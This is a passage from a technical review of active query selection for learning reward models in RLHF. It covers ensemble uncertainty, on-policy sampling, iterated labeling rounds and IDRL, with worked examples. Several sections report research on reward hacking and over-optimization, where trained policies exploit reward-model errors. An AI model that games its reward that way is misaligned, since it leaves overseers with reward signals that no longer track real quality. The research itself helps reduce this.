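Here y is 1 if the labeler preferred the first response and 0 otherwise, p is the predicted probability of that preference, s is the variance of the weight, H is the slope of p with respect to the weight, and V is the variance of the noise in the answer. Suppose the weight is estimated at 0 with a variance of 1, and the responses differ by 1 in the relevant feature. Then p = 0.5 and H = 0.25, and setting V = 0.25 gives K = 0.8. If the labeler prefers the first response, the estimate rises to 0.4 and the variance falls to 0.8. The update does not require reprocessing earlier answers.

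To choose the next query, PreferenceEKF draws 100 sets of weights from its current distribution and uses them to compute the expected information gain of the pairs in the pool.

Zhou and Biyik tested PreferenceEKF on 12 simulated control tasks, including running robots, a hand twirling a pen, and mazes. They compared it with a five-member ensemble, a Laplace approximation over the whole network, dropout (which switches off random parts of a network for each prediction), and a sampler that explores the possible weights of the last layer. Each method could make 60 queries, and the simulated labeler answered roughly 5% to 15% of them wrongly. They scored each method by how quickly it learned to predict held-out choices. PreferenceEKF clearly beat the ensemble, dropout and the Laplace approximation. It did about as well as the sampler, but took 12 minutes instead of 13 hours.

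Little of this advantage came from choosing queries. PreferenceEKF scored only 0.01 higher with chosen queries than with random ones, which is not statistically significant, while the ensemble scored 0.12 higher. The reported differences imply that PreferenceEKF with random queries still scored about 0.04 higher than the ensemble with chosen ones, so it seems to learn more from the answers it gets.

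All five methods did at least as well as random selection when they chose comparisons by expected information gain. With either variance or entropy sampling, at least one method did worse than random. One possible reason for the variance result is that variance ignores the labeler's noise. Suppose two sampled models predict preference probabilities of 0.5 and 0.7 for one pair, and 0.79 and 0.99 for another. The variance is the same for both pairs, but the expected information gain is 0.03 bits for the first and 0.09 for the second, where answers are more predictable.

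With real answers from crowd workers, choosing queries did not help any of the methods, and none predicted the answers well. Zhou and Biyik suspect that the workers had conflicting preferences, which a distribution with a single peak cannot represent.

Zhou and Biyik also trained policies on the learned rewards. All the active methods led to policies of similar quality, about as good as policies trained on the true reward or slightly worse, so the gains in predicting choices did not lead to better policies. However, the policies learned from a fixed set of recorded behavior, so they had less opportunity to discover behavior that the reward model overrates. Zhou and Biyik point out that the reward may also have little effect on such training when the recordings come from experts. The experiment therefore can't show whether the methods would differ under stronger optimization. It is also unclear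 whether the filter would work for reward models the size of a language model.

### Why the most uncertain pairs repeat each other

With a fast filter, researchers can choose each question after seeing the previous answer. Shin and his coauthors could not update their ensemble quickly enough to do this, and large language models take even longer to retrain. Teams therefore usually send labelers a batch of pairs. The most uncertain pairs make a poor batch because they are often uncertain for the same reason. If labelers have compared few legal answers, for example, many pairs of legal answers will have high uncertainty scores.

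For example, three pairs might each have a predicted probability of 50%. The variance of the reward difference is 4 for the first pair, 4 for a near-copy of it, and 3 for an unrelated pair. Under the D-optimal approximation from the previous section, the three queries would give 0.50, 0.50 and 0.40 bits on their own. After a labeler answers the first query, the variance for the near-copy falls to 2, and querying it would give only 0.29 bits. The unrelated pair is now the better second query, although it started with the lowest score.

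Avoiding this requires knowing how uncertain the answer to each query is and how the answers to two queries depend on each other. Zhou and Biyik write that epistemic neural networks focus on this joint uncertainty, but they leave testing these networks to future work.

*Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo et al., 2024) introduces BAL-PM, a method that reduces repetition by spreading out the prompts. It scores a query by both the reward model's epistemic uncertainty and how much the query's prompt would raise the entropy of the selected prompts, measured in the base language model's feature space. This entropy is higher when the prompts are more spread out, so a prompt close to earlier choices adds little. Melo and colleagues found that the entropy term was crucial for avoiding redundant queries.

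Melo and colleagues warn that BAL-PM depends heavily on the quality of the base model's features. Nonsensical prompts can get high scores if they are scattered across the feature space. Diverse prompts also don't guarantee that the queries test different errors. If a reward model overrates long answers, 50 comparisons of long and short answers to 50 unrelated prompts could all test the same flaw. Melo and colleagues leave the effect on trained policies to future work.

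### Errors that every member shares

A more serious problem arises when the models in an ensemble make the same mistake. Suppose all five members predict a 95% chance that labelers will prefer a long, confident and wrong answer to a short, correct one. Because their predictions are identical, the variance and the expected information gain are both zero. Neither criterion would select the pair, even though a labeler's answer could correct an error that the policy is about to exploit.

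Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, showed that this happens in practice. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then trained each as a reward model five times. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on data like their training data but diverged on responses from trained policies. Models with different pretraining seeds diverged more than models that shared one.

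That diversity helped on a summarization task, where best-of-n sampling beat the starting policy 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared a pretraining seed, and 90% with an ensemble whose members used different seeds. But pretraining a large language model several times costs far more than repeating the final stage of training.

Even the more diverse ensembles did not prevent reward hacking. In the data for a chatbot task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses were lists. After training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's responses were lists. On one summarization task, summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. On another, which rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Policies trained against individual reward models from the ensemble changed in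 the same ways.

Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles can estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected responses, but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may make the same error. They suspect that dropout and epistemic neural networks have the same weakness. The variance of a last-layer Laplace approximation, by contrast, grows as a response's features move away from those in the comparisons. It could therefore flag an unusual response that every ensemble member overrates, provided the features capture what is unusual about it. But the D-optimal score also includes the factor P(1 − P), where P is the reward model's predicted probability that one response is preferred to the other. This factor lowers the score of comparisons the model is confident about, and at P = 0.95 it is only about a fifth of its maximum.

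Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, separate the two kinds of error mathematically. Suppose each of J reward models makes an error c that they all share, plus an independent error of its own, u. Then

variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

expected disagreement = Var(u) · (J − 1)/J.

Adding models to the ensemble reduces only u's contribution to the average error, and the models' disagreement does not depend on c, the error they share. If Var(c) is 4 and Var(u) is 0.1, four models have an expected disagreement of 0.075, but the variance of their average error is just over 4.

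Afrin and Shihab also prove that no analysis of the scores alone can reveal the shared error. Suppose some response's true quality were one point lower and every model's error on it one point higher. All the scores would stay the same, so telling the two situations apart takes outside evidence, such as a human judgment, or further assumptions.

In one of their tests, an average of four models was only about as reliable as 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.56 between the models' errors. This test measured errors against another learned model rather than the truth, and noise in that model looks exactly like shared error, so the true correlation may be lower. They also had five models pick the best of 32 attempts at math problems with known answers. Averaging the five scores led to a correct pick 2.8 percentage points more often than using a single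 model. No other way of combining the scores, including one that penalized disagreement, did significantly better. The model generating the attempts solved only 3% of the problems, so the test could not detect small differences.

A larger ensemble doesn't correct errors that its members share either. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, the resulting policy approaches the one that is optimal for the members' expected reward. That policy is the best one possible if the expected reward is correct, but if the reward is biased, the policy is optimized for the bias. Under the standard objective, with a penalty coefficient τ of 0.5, overrating a response by 2 points multiplies its probability relative to correctly rated responses by e⁴, or about 55. Adding members does not reduce that factor if they all overrate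 the response by that much.

Selecting comparisons by disagreement can therefore use up the whole labeling budget without testing the errors that matter most. Random selection might find these errors because it doesn't depend on the uncertainty estimate, but the chance is small if responses that reveal them are rare in the pool. A conflict between the policy's preferences and the reward model's scores may also be a sign of error.

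### Avoiding uncertain responses or asking about them

*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) reviews earlier work and distinguishes two main uses of uncertainty estimates in reward training. Developers can lower the reward of uncertain responses so that the policy avoids them, or ask labelers about those responses.

Suppose the reward model gives response A a score of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and response B a score of 1.5 with a standard deviation of 1.0. Subtracting one standard deviation as a penalty for uncertainty leaves A with 0.9 and B with 0.5, so training favors A. This is sensible if B is overrated, but if both scores are correct, the policy loses 0.5 in reward. A human comparison of A and B would help show whether B is overrated. But the penalty can make such comparisons harder to obtain, because a policy that avoids responses like B stops producing them for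 the candidate pool.

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, offer a recent example of the cautious approach. For each prompt, the policy produces a group of responses, and standard training makes a response more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. Ono and colleagues calculate how far the reward model's last-layer weights would have to move to reverse that decision:

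Δ = |reward − group average| / distance between the response's features and the group's average features.

They then multiply the response's influence on training by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε sets the degree of caution. For example, suppose ε is 0.1 and two responses each have features a distance of 2 from the average. If the first has a reward 0.5 above the average, its Δ is 0.5/2 = 0.25 and it keeps 60% of its influence. If the second has a reward only 0.1 above the average, its Δ is 0.1/2 = 0.05 and its multiplier is −1, so training makes it less likely instead of more likely.

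On summarization and chatbot tasks, this method had the highest win rate in most settings, as judged by a gold reward model. It needs neither an ensemble nor the original comparisons. Because it uses neither, however, Δ measures how fragile a decision is, not how much evidence supports it. A change in the weights counts the same whether thousands of comparisons bear on it or none do. A response that the reward model rates far too highly can therefore have a large Δ and keep almost all its influence.

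*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) discounts rewards where an ensemble's value estimates or the annotators' ratings disagree. Such caution relies on the assumption, which Singha makes explicit, that low uncertainty guarantees a small expected error in the reward. Errors shared by the ensemble members or by the annotators violate that assumption.

Even when caution works, it doesn't improve the reward model. Ono and colleagues' method leaves the reward model's weights unchanged, so after training nobody knows whether the responses the method discouraged were good or bad. The next policy trained on the same reward model will be subject to the same uncertainty.

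## Finding the responses the optimizer moves toward

Labelers can correct an overrated response only if it appears in a query, so the candidate pool has to contain the responses that training will favor. Developers can roughly predict these responses because the standard objective has a known solution.

### Where the probability goes

With learned reward r, reference policy π_ref and penalty coefficient τ (many papers call it β), the policy that maximizes the standard objective is

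π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/τ) / Z.

Z is the sum of π_ref · exp(r/τ) over all responses to the prompt, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training only approximates this policy, but the formula shows which responses gain probability.

Suppose a prompt has four possible responses with learned rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 4. The reference policy gives the first three a probability of 33% each and the last a probability of 1%. The table shows the optimal policy at three strengths of the penalty.

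| Response | Learned reward | Reference | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 33% | 7.8% | 0.7% | under 0.001% |
| B | 1 | 33% | 21.3% | 4.8% | 0.02% |
| C | 2 | 33% | 57.9% | 35.6% | 1.1% |
| D | 4 | 1% | 13.0% | 58.9% | 98.9% |

Suppose the reward model scores A, B and C correctly, but D deserves a 0. As the penalty weakens, the average learned reward rises from 1.03 under the reference policy to 1.89, 3.12 and 3.98. Average true quality rises from 0.99 to 1.37, then falls to 0.76 and 0.02. One wrong score, on a response the reference policy almost never gives, is enough to cause this over-optimization. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove in general that the influence of the learned reward grows exponentially as the penalty weakens.

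If pairs of responses are sampled from the reference policy, only 2% of them will include D. With 50 pairs for this prompt, there is a 37% chance that none will include D, and no selection criterion can pick a query that isn't in the pool. Language models have far more than four possible responses, and the ones that training ends up favoring can have probabilities well below 1% under the reference policy.

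### Three ways to build the pool

The simplest remedy is to sample pairs from the current policy. At τ = 0.5, 83% of pairs from the optimized policy contain D. This works less well once the policy almost always produces D. At τ = 0.25, 98% of pairs are D against D, so the labeler has nothing to choose between. Only 2% compare D with another response, which is no better than sampling from the reference policy. Pairing one response from the optimized policy with one from the reference policy solves the problem here, because 98% of those pairs compare D with another response. A language model rarely repeats itself word for word, but a policy that has converged on one style will produce pairs that differ little in the features that matter.

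Another way is to use best-of-n sampling from the reference policy and show labelers only the highest-scoring responses, which takes extra computation instead of extra labels. A sample of 300 responses has a 95% chance of containing D. Rarer responses need larger samples, and one with a probability of one in a million would need about 3 million for the same chance. Reinforcement learning can reach such responses with less computation because it makes them more likely step by step.

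A team can also construct the behavior it wants to ask about. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, introduced a method called ReQueST that does this for simulated agents. It first learns a model of how the environment responds to actions. It then searches for the behavior b that maximizes

J(b) + λ log p(b),

where p(b) is the probability of the behavior under the learned model and λ sets how realistic the behavior has to be. J is one of four quantities: the learned reward, the disagreement within an ensemble of reward models, the distance from behavior that the user has already labeled, or the negative of the learned reward. The last of these turns up behavior that the reward model considers unsafe, so that the user can confirm it.

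When J is the learned reward r, this expression has the same form as τ times the logarithm of the optimal policy, which is r + τ log π_ref plus a constant. If p is the reference policy and λ = τ, the search therefore finds the response that the optimized policy is most likely to give. In the four-response example, this is C at λ = 1 and D at λ = 0.5.

Reddy and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that must reach a goal on a flat map while avoiding a trap. The initial demonstrations moved up and to the right to the goal, and the reward model extrapolated that continuing in that direction past the goal was also good. The first reward-maximizing queries therefore landed in the far corner of the map, where a simulated user labeled them neutral. These labels corrected the error before any agent had acted on it.

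Their experiments don't show that reward-maximizing queries are essential, though. On the map task, the uncertainty queries were the only one of the four kinds whose removal hurt performance. In a car-racing game, dropping the reward-minimizing queries hurt most, because the agent rarely drives off the road unless the method searches for such cases. ReQueST also worked best in that game when its queries kept to behavior that was feasible under the learned model, and Reddy and colleagues note that people can find unrealistic queries hard to interpret.

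The users in these tests were programs that labeled single steps as good, unsafe or neutral rather than comparing pairs. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) later used ReQueST with human contractors to train an agent to collect objects in a 3D world. The agent showed an order of magnitude less unsafe behavior than one trained with standard reinforcement learning. That comparison covers the whole method, so it doesn't isolate the effect of choosing the queries this way.

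A language model's policy already generates realistic text. Developers could get a similar effect by training a trial policy with a weak penalty and sending its responses to labelers before training the policy they intend to release.

### When informative queries miss the policy

Many methods for training simulated robots choose their queries from a store of everything the agent has done since training began. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this explains why carefully chosen queries often do little better than random ones. The store contains a lot of behavior the agent has abandoned. Queries about that behavior can improve the reward model overall but do little for the current policy.

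They first showed this on a map where an agent had to walk to a goal, using only eight queries in total. The queries with the most ensemble disagreement mostly concerned places the current policy did not visit, and so did queries chosen at random from all the stored clips. On three simulated walking and running tasks, they then calculated how likely the current policy was to take the actions in each clip chosen for comparison. This likelihood was low for clips chosen by PEBBLE, a widely used method that selects by disagreement.

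Their alternative is to choose clips at random from the agent's most recent behavior, usually its last ten attempts at the task. It uses one reward model, whereas the methods they compared it with, PEBBLE and SURF, train three and choose clips on which the three disagree. With 100 queries on a walking task, their method's average final score was 803, compared with 611 for SURF and 389 for PEBBLE. An agent trained on the true reward scored 949. The advantage was less clear on tasks with a robot arm. The arm opened a drawer in 65% of attempts with their method and 58% with PEBBLE, but the standard deviation across runs was over 40 percentage points for both.

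These scores overstate the effect of the new way of choosing queries, because the full method also changes how the agent reuses old experience and cuts each labeled clip into several shorter ones. When Hu and colleagues added only the new way of choosing queries to PEBBLE, performance improved considerably on the three walking and running tasks. Performance fell when they took 20% or 50% of the queries from all stored experience and the rest from recent behavior. Most of the labels came from a program that knew the true reward, but the method also beat PEBBLE on a running task with 100 answers from two people.

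Hu and colleagues support the idea with a rough bound. Let ε be the average error of the reward model on the behavior that the current policy produces, and let γ be the discount factor, which sets how much less a reward counts with each step of delay. The reward model's errors can then distort the estimated value of the policy by at most

ε/(1 − γ),

which is 100ε when γ is 0.99. Errors on behavior that the policy never produces do not enter the bound at all. However, the bound concerns only the value of the current policy. It doesn't say whether a different policy would be better, and finding that out requires rewards for behavior that the current policy avoids.

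Recent behavior is only an approximation to what the policy would do now. Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DUO*, measure this directly and combine it with uncertainty and diversity. Their method has three steps:

- It adds up the log-probabilities that the current policy gives to the actions in each stored attempt. Attempts with a below-average total have no chance of selection. Above the average, the chance grows in proportion to the number of standard deviations, so an attempt two standard deviations above is twice as likely to supply clips as one that is one above.
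- It discards pairs of clips when all the reward models in an ensemble favor the same clip. It ranks the remaining pairs by the gap between the highest and lowest predicted probability. Predictions of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 give a gap of 0.8.
- It describes each remaining pair by the predicted difference in reward at every time step, groups pairs with similar descriptions, and sends the most typical pair from each group to the labeler.

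An older attempt can therefore still supply queries if the current policy might well repeat it. However, the discarding step usually removes the pairs that would expose an error shared by every reward model, even if the policy constantly produces the behavior they misjudge.

Feng and colleagues compared DUO with five other methods, including the one by Hu and colleagues, on three locomotion tasks and four tasks with a robot arm. DUO performed best on most of them. It fell slightly behind Hu and colleagues' method on one running task, and on a walking task when the simulated labeler made random mistakes. On a door-opening task, all the methods reached similar final performance, but DUO used about 2,760 queries, while the others used almost their full budget. Removing any one of DUO's three steps lowered its performance.

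Part of DUO's advantage comes from timing. Its grouping step sends fewer pairs in each batch, so the same budget lasts until later in training. When Feng and colleagues spread out the other methods' queries similarly on a four-legged walking task, they all improved, but DUO stayed ahead. Labels collected later concern behavior closer to the final policy's, so it makes sense that they help under any selection rule.

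They also ran a small test with one person, who already knew the task and answered 150 queries for each method. The goal was for a four-legged robot to stand and wave a hind leg. The robot succeeded in all ten trials after training with DUO and could hardly stand up after training with PEBBLE.

In language-model training, the counterpart of old behavior is a dataset of answers the policy did not write. In *Cost-Effective Proxy Reward Model Construction with On-Policy and Active Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that a scoring model generally worked better when trained on judgments of the policy's own responses than on judgments of existing example answers. The example answers were mostly good, so the scoring model had few bad ones to learn from. Trained on 1,700 judgments from GPT, the scoring model could label about nine times as many pairs for training the policy. Judging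 a diverse set of the policy's responses instead of a random set added only about 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points on a multiple-choice knowledge test.

### Conflict between the policy and the reward model

Sampling from the current policy requires training one first. In *Targeting Misalignment*, Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025) look for reward errors before that training by finding responses that the reward model and the starting policy score very differently. They call the starting policy the base policy and also use it as the reference policy.

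For each prompt, their method samples eight responses from the base policy. It records each response's learned reward and its log-probability under the base policy. The two are on different scales, so the method standardizes both within the prompt by subtracting the mean of the sampled responses and dividing by their standard deviation. The conflict score of a response is

|standardized reward − standardized log-probability|.

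For example, suppose a sample contains each of the four responses A to D once. D's reward is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean and its log-probability is 1.7 below, so its conflict score is about 3.3. The scores for A, B and C are 1.8, 1.1 and 0.4.

The method also compares how the two models rank the sampled responses. It counts the pairs of responses that both models put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement. In the example it is −0.5, because the models disagree about how D ranks against each of the other three responses, and the base policy ranks those three equally.

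A prompt qualifies for labeling if this ranking agreement is below one threshold and the average conflict score of its responses is above another. The method then sends all of the prompt's sampled responses for labeling. If too many prompts qualify for the budget, it keeps those with the highest average conflict scores. Developers use the labels to update the reward model, then train the policy with the updated model.

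Liu and colleagues tested this on safety and helpfulness. The base policy and the reward model were Pythia models with 6.9 billion and 1 billion parameters, both small by current standards. For safety, they trained the two models on mostly different categories of harm, leaving some categories that neither had seen. One conflict came from an unseen category, where the reward model gave a high score to advice on secretly dumping toxic chemicals.

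They compared the method with labeling the same number of randomly chosen responses. The labels came from either a larger reward model or GPT-4o, not from people. A larger "gold" reward model then scored the trained policies. The table shows the scores at the conflict threshold that worked best for each task. Higher scores are better for helpfulness, and lower scores are better for safety.

| Task | Labeler | No new labels | Random selection | Selection by conflict |
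|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Reward model | −2.32 | 1.03 | 3.36 |
| Helpfulness | GPT-4o | −2.32 | 1.06 | 3.31 |
| Safety | Reward model | 3.92 | −0.64 | −2.90 |
| Safety | GPT-4o | 3.92 | −1.46 | −3.53 |

The gains are large, and they are similar with GPT-4o as the labeler, so they don't depend on the reward model that supplied the other labels. The safety results are less stable than they appear in the table. At the two lower conflict thresholds, with the reward model as labeler, selection by conflict scored about 1.6 and random selection about 2.3. Both scores are far worse than those at the highest threshold.

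Raising the threshold also reduces the number of labels, and Liu and colleagues gave random selection the same reduced number. Random selection still improved from 2.27 to −0.64. Something besides the choice of labels must affect these scores, so it is harder to tell how much of the 2.26-point gap at the highest threshold comes from the conflict score.

The theory behind the score also relies on an oversimplified optimal policy. Liu and colleagues make a response's probability proportional to exp(r), with no reference policy and no penalty. Reward and log-probability then rise and fall together, so a difference between them looks like a mistake. In the full formula, the reward determines how far the optimal policy should move from the base policy. An accurate reward model can therefore conflict strongly with the base policy, and training would achieve nothing if the two always agreed. A high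 conflict score is a better guide to which responses will gain or lose a lot of probability than to which rewards are wrong, but that is still a good reason to check those responses.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the reward model is right in some conflicts. They send these to labelers too because it is hard to tell them from conflicts where the reward model is wrong. The conflict score can also miss errors, because it will be low if the base policy already favors flattering answers and the reward model overrates them.

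The method also finds only responses that the base policy produces. In the four-response example, eight samples from the reference policy have about an 8% chance of including D, the response with the most conflict. Later rounds sample from the updated policy, which would help, but the main comparison used one round.

### Repeated rounds of labeling

Correcting one error changes which responses the policy moves toward. In the four-response example, the optimal policy at τ = 0.25 gives D almost all the probability and C about 1%. If labelers bring D's score down from 4 to 0, C's share rises to 98%. An error in C's score, which hardly mattered before the correction, now affects almost all of the policy's output.

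This is the reason for collecting comparisons in rounds, with new responses each time. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) measured the effect of these rounds. In each of four rounds, they used the latest policy to generate pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, labeled the pairs with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model, trained a new reward model, and trained the policy against it. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the reward models had 70 million.

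In the first round, the gold score dropped below zero once the policy had moved about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at similar distances, provided each round restarted from the original policy. This held even when Wolf and colleagues trained each reward model only on the newest comparisons, so the improvement did not require a larger training set. Comparisons from a later policy were more useful than the same number from the starting policy.

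Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best. It also gave the fourth reward model about four times as much data as the first, so the advantage of pooling reflects the amount of data as well as when it was collected. A training set of constant size drawn from all rounds did about as well as the newest round alone.

Where the policy restarted mattered as much, and returning to the original policy each round was most reliable. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy instead, it over-optimized in the second round and did not recover. Its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round, even though the reward model kept receiving new comparisons. New comparisons can correct a reward model without undoing what the policy has already learned from its errors. The policy's responses had also become less varied by then, so further training had fewer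 kinds of response to learn from. Starting from a mixture of old and new weights led to steady improvement on average, but runs that had over-optimized badly still did not recover.

Repeated rounds of comparisons reduce over-optimization, but the gains became small after three rounds, and some over-optimization remained after four with every variant. Wolf and colleagues also compared the whole distribution of learned scores with the distribution of gold scores during training. The mismatch was lowest when the policy's responses resembled those in the newest comparisons, and in every round it rose again as the policy moved farther away from them.

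Shorter rounds would keep the labels closer to the policy, but in every round people must answer queries and developers must retrain the reward model. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, consider that full retraining at every step requires too many resources. They update only a small part of the reward model, using the policy's internal activations and no new labels. This helps the reward model adapt as the policy changes, and it raised win rates on dialogue and summarization. However, the updates treat the response with the highest learned reward as better than the one with the lowest. If the reward model has those two in the wrong order, the update reinforces the mistake.

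### What on-policy queries miss

Sampling from the policy exposes overrated responses but rarely underrated ones. Suppose A, which has a learned reward of 0, is actually the best of the four responses. The optimal policy at τ = 0.25 produces A about once in 270,000 samples, so a team that queries only the policy's own responses will almost certainly never ask about it. A's learned reward then stays low, and the policy continues to produce it rarely. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) similarly argues that the usual way of sampling over repeated rounds explores inefficiently because it relies on the policy's own randomness.

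The policy's responses also leave out dangers it has not yet encountered. In Reddy and colleagues' map task, the agent started in one corner during training, and the trap was near the opposite corner. Queries drawn from the policy's behavior never included the trap, so the reward model did not learn that it was unsafe. When the agent then started next to the trap, it failed 75% of the time. With ReQueST, which could generate queries about any position on the map, the agent never entered the trap.

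That advantage depended on the change of starting point. When Reddy and colleagues tested agents under the same conditions as in training, ReQueST did no better than querying the policy's own behavior, and sometimes did worse. Labels about places the agent would never go were wasted in that case. For a language model, the equivalent question is whether users will send prompts unlike those in training.

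This helps explain why Hu and colleagues found that exploratory queries hurt. They tested their agents on the same tasks they had trained on, so the agents faced no new conditions. The agents also explored on their own because the training method rewarded them for varying their actions, and removing that reward lowered performance. Labelers could therefore still see good new behavior from the policy. A language-model policy that gives D 99% of the time would show them little new behavior.

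The extra queries in that experiment were also a weak form of exploration, because they came at random from everything the agent had done, including its early failures, and could include promising behavior only by chance. The result is therefore weak evidence about queries chosen to find underrated responses. One way to choose such queries is to take several reward functions that fit the answers so far, work out the best policy under each, and ask about responses on which those policies differ.

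## Information about which policy is best

Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021) turn this idea into a selection criterion, IDRL, in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*. IDRL measures how much an answer narrows down the difference in quality between two policies that could each be the best, whereas expected information gain measures how much it narrows down the reward function.

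### Two questions instead of four

In Lindner and colleagues' example, a robot has four moves to collect food for a person on a small map with walls. The map contains a cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn. The robot doesn't know how much the person likes each item, but it can ask for ratings. Two routes could be best. Both pass the cherry and neither passes the pear, so the robot can choose between the routes by asking only about the apple and the corn. A method that tries to learn the whole reward function equally well would ask about all four items.

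IDRL finds such questions in larger problems by repeating four steps:

1. Draw several reward functions from the posterior and train a policy on each. These are the candidate policies.
2. For every two candidates, calculate how uncertain the difference in their returns is, and keep the two with the most uncertain difference. A policy's return is the total reward it collects on average.
3. From the candidate pool, choose the query whose answer should reduce that uncertainty the most.
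4. Send the query to the labeler and update the posterior with the answer.

When the budget runs out, IDRL trains a final policy on the posterior's average reward.

A policy's return is the sum of each state's reward times how often the policy visits that state. If the posterior is normal, the difference between two returns is normal too, and an answer lowers its variance by

Cov(answer, return difference)² / Var(answer).

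Suppose the four food rewards are independent with a variance of 1, the ratings are exact, and one route includes the cherry and the apple while the other includes the cherry and the corn. The difference in return is the apple's reward minus the corn's, which has a variance of 2. A rating of the apple has a covariance of 1 with that difference, so it lowers the variance to 1, and a rating of the corn then lowers it to 0. A rating of the cherry or the pear has a covariance of 0 with the difference and leaves its variance unchanged, even though all four ratings give the same amount of information about the reward function.

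Learning the cherry's rating would make each route's return more certain, but it wouldn't help show which route is better, because the cherry adds the same amount to both returns. Comparisons could reveal only the difference between those returns. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) proves a related result for learning from observed behavior: the data can determine differences in value between policies even when many reward functions remain possible.

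For response pairs scored by a weighted sum of features, let d be the difference between the average feature vectors of two policies' responses. As before, v is the feature difference between the two responses in a query, M is the information so far, and P is the predicted probability of preferring the first response. The comparison lowers the variance of the return difference by about

P(1 − P)(dᵀM⁻¹v)² / (1 + P(1 − P)vᵀM⁻¹v).

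The D-optimal score includes every part of this formula except d, which depends on the policies' probabilities. In the earlier example, with 4 units of information about one feature and 1 unit about another, the D-optimal score was higher for a 90% predictable query about the less-studied feature than for a balanced query about the better-studied one. If the candidate policies' responses differ only in the better-studied feature, the predictable query leaves the variance of the return difference at 0.250, while the balanced query lowers it to 0.235.

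### Why the identity of the best policy is the wrong target

Lindner and colleagues reject a more obvious goal, information about which policy is best, for two reasons. It requires the probability that each possible policy is best, which nobody can compute in general, and it gives too much weight to distinguishing between policies that are almost equally good.

Suppose a policy has to choose between two poems for one prompt and between two medical answers for another. The posterior for the difference in reward between the poems has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.01. For the medical answers, the mean is 1.28 and the standard deviation is 1, so there is a 10% chance that the answer with the lower estimate is better. The uncertainty about which option is best is 1 bit for the poems and 0.47 bits for the medical answers, so a criterion based on this uncertainty would favor settling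 the choice of poem. But picking the wrong poem loses little reward, and the expected loss from going with the current estimates is 0.004 for the poems, compared with about 0.05 for the medical answers.

The difference in return corrects this because it is measured in units of reward. Nearly all the uncertainty about the difference comes from the medical answers, so IDRL selects queries about those.

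However, the pair of candidates whose difference in return has the highest variance may not be the pair with the highest expected loss from a wrong choice. For example, IDRL would prioritize two candidates whose difference in return has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5 over two whose difference has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Choosing a policy with the highest expected return has an expected loss of 0.06 for the first pair and 0.40 for the second. The way IDRL generates candidates limits this problem because it rarely produces policies that are very unlikely to be best.

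### What IDRL saved

Lindner and colleagues tested IDRL with labels simulated from the true reward. On 10-by-10 maps with random walls and objects, it found better policies than the other methods with a limited number of queries, for both ratings and comparisons. One of those methods, which chose the query that would change the current policy the most, did worse because a large change is not always an improvement. It also has to train a policy for every query it considers.

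The largest gains came in a corridor of 13 cells, where a simulated robot had to move forward and stop at a goal. The labeler rated short clips of behavior. The table shows regret after 20 queries, which is how much less return the trained policy collected than a policy trained on the true reward.

| Selection method | Swimmer robot | Ant robot |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
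| Search for the highest-rated clip | 12.0 | 17.5 |
| IDRL, candidates updated after every query | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, candidates trained only at the start | 7.6 | 12 |

Choosing queries by information gain about the reward did no better than choosing them at random. It spread the queries over the whole corridor, while IDRL started with clips near the robot's starting position and moved along the corridor as the robot learned to travel farther. The last two rows show that most of IDRL's benefit depended on keeping the candidates up to date, especially for the ant.

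IDRL takes a lot of computation. It ran for about 40 hours in each corridor, while the other methods ran for 2 to 3 hours. Training the candidate policies only once cut IDRL's running time to about 20 hours for the swimmer and 10 for the ant.

The corridor results come from numerical ratings, which carry more information than a choice between two clips. IDRL's advantage was smaller with comparisons. In a driving simulator, where labelers compared whole trajectories, it did only slightly better than choosing queries by information gain about the reward. The simulator's reward depended on a few features, so learning all of it was not much harder than learning the part relevant to which policy is best.

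Lindner and colleagues also built a version for neural networks, with a Laplace approximation over the last layer and three candidate policies. They tested it on eight standard control tasks, most of them locomotion, with 1,400 comparisons each. On average, it learned good policies faster than random selection did. It was clearly better on a hopping task, about equal on a walking task, and worse on a few others, including HalfCheetah, a running task and the only one on which the researchers had tuned the method's settings. They did only five runs per task, and each took about 80 hours on a GPU, compared with 20 for the alternatives.

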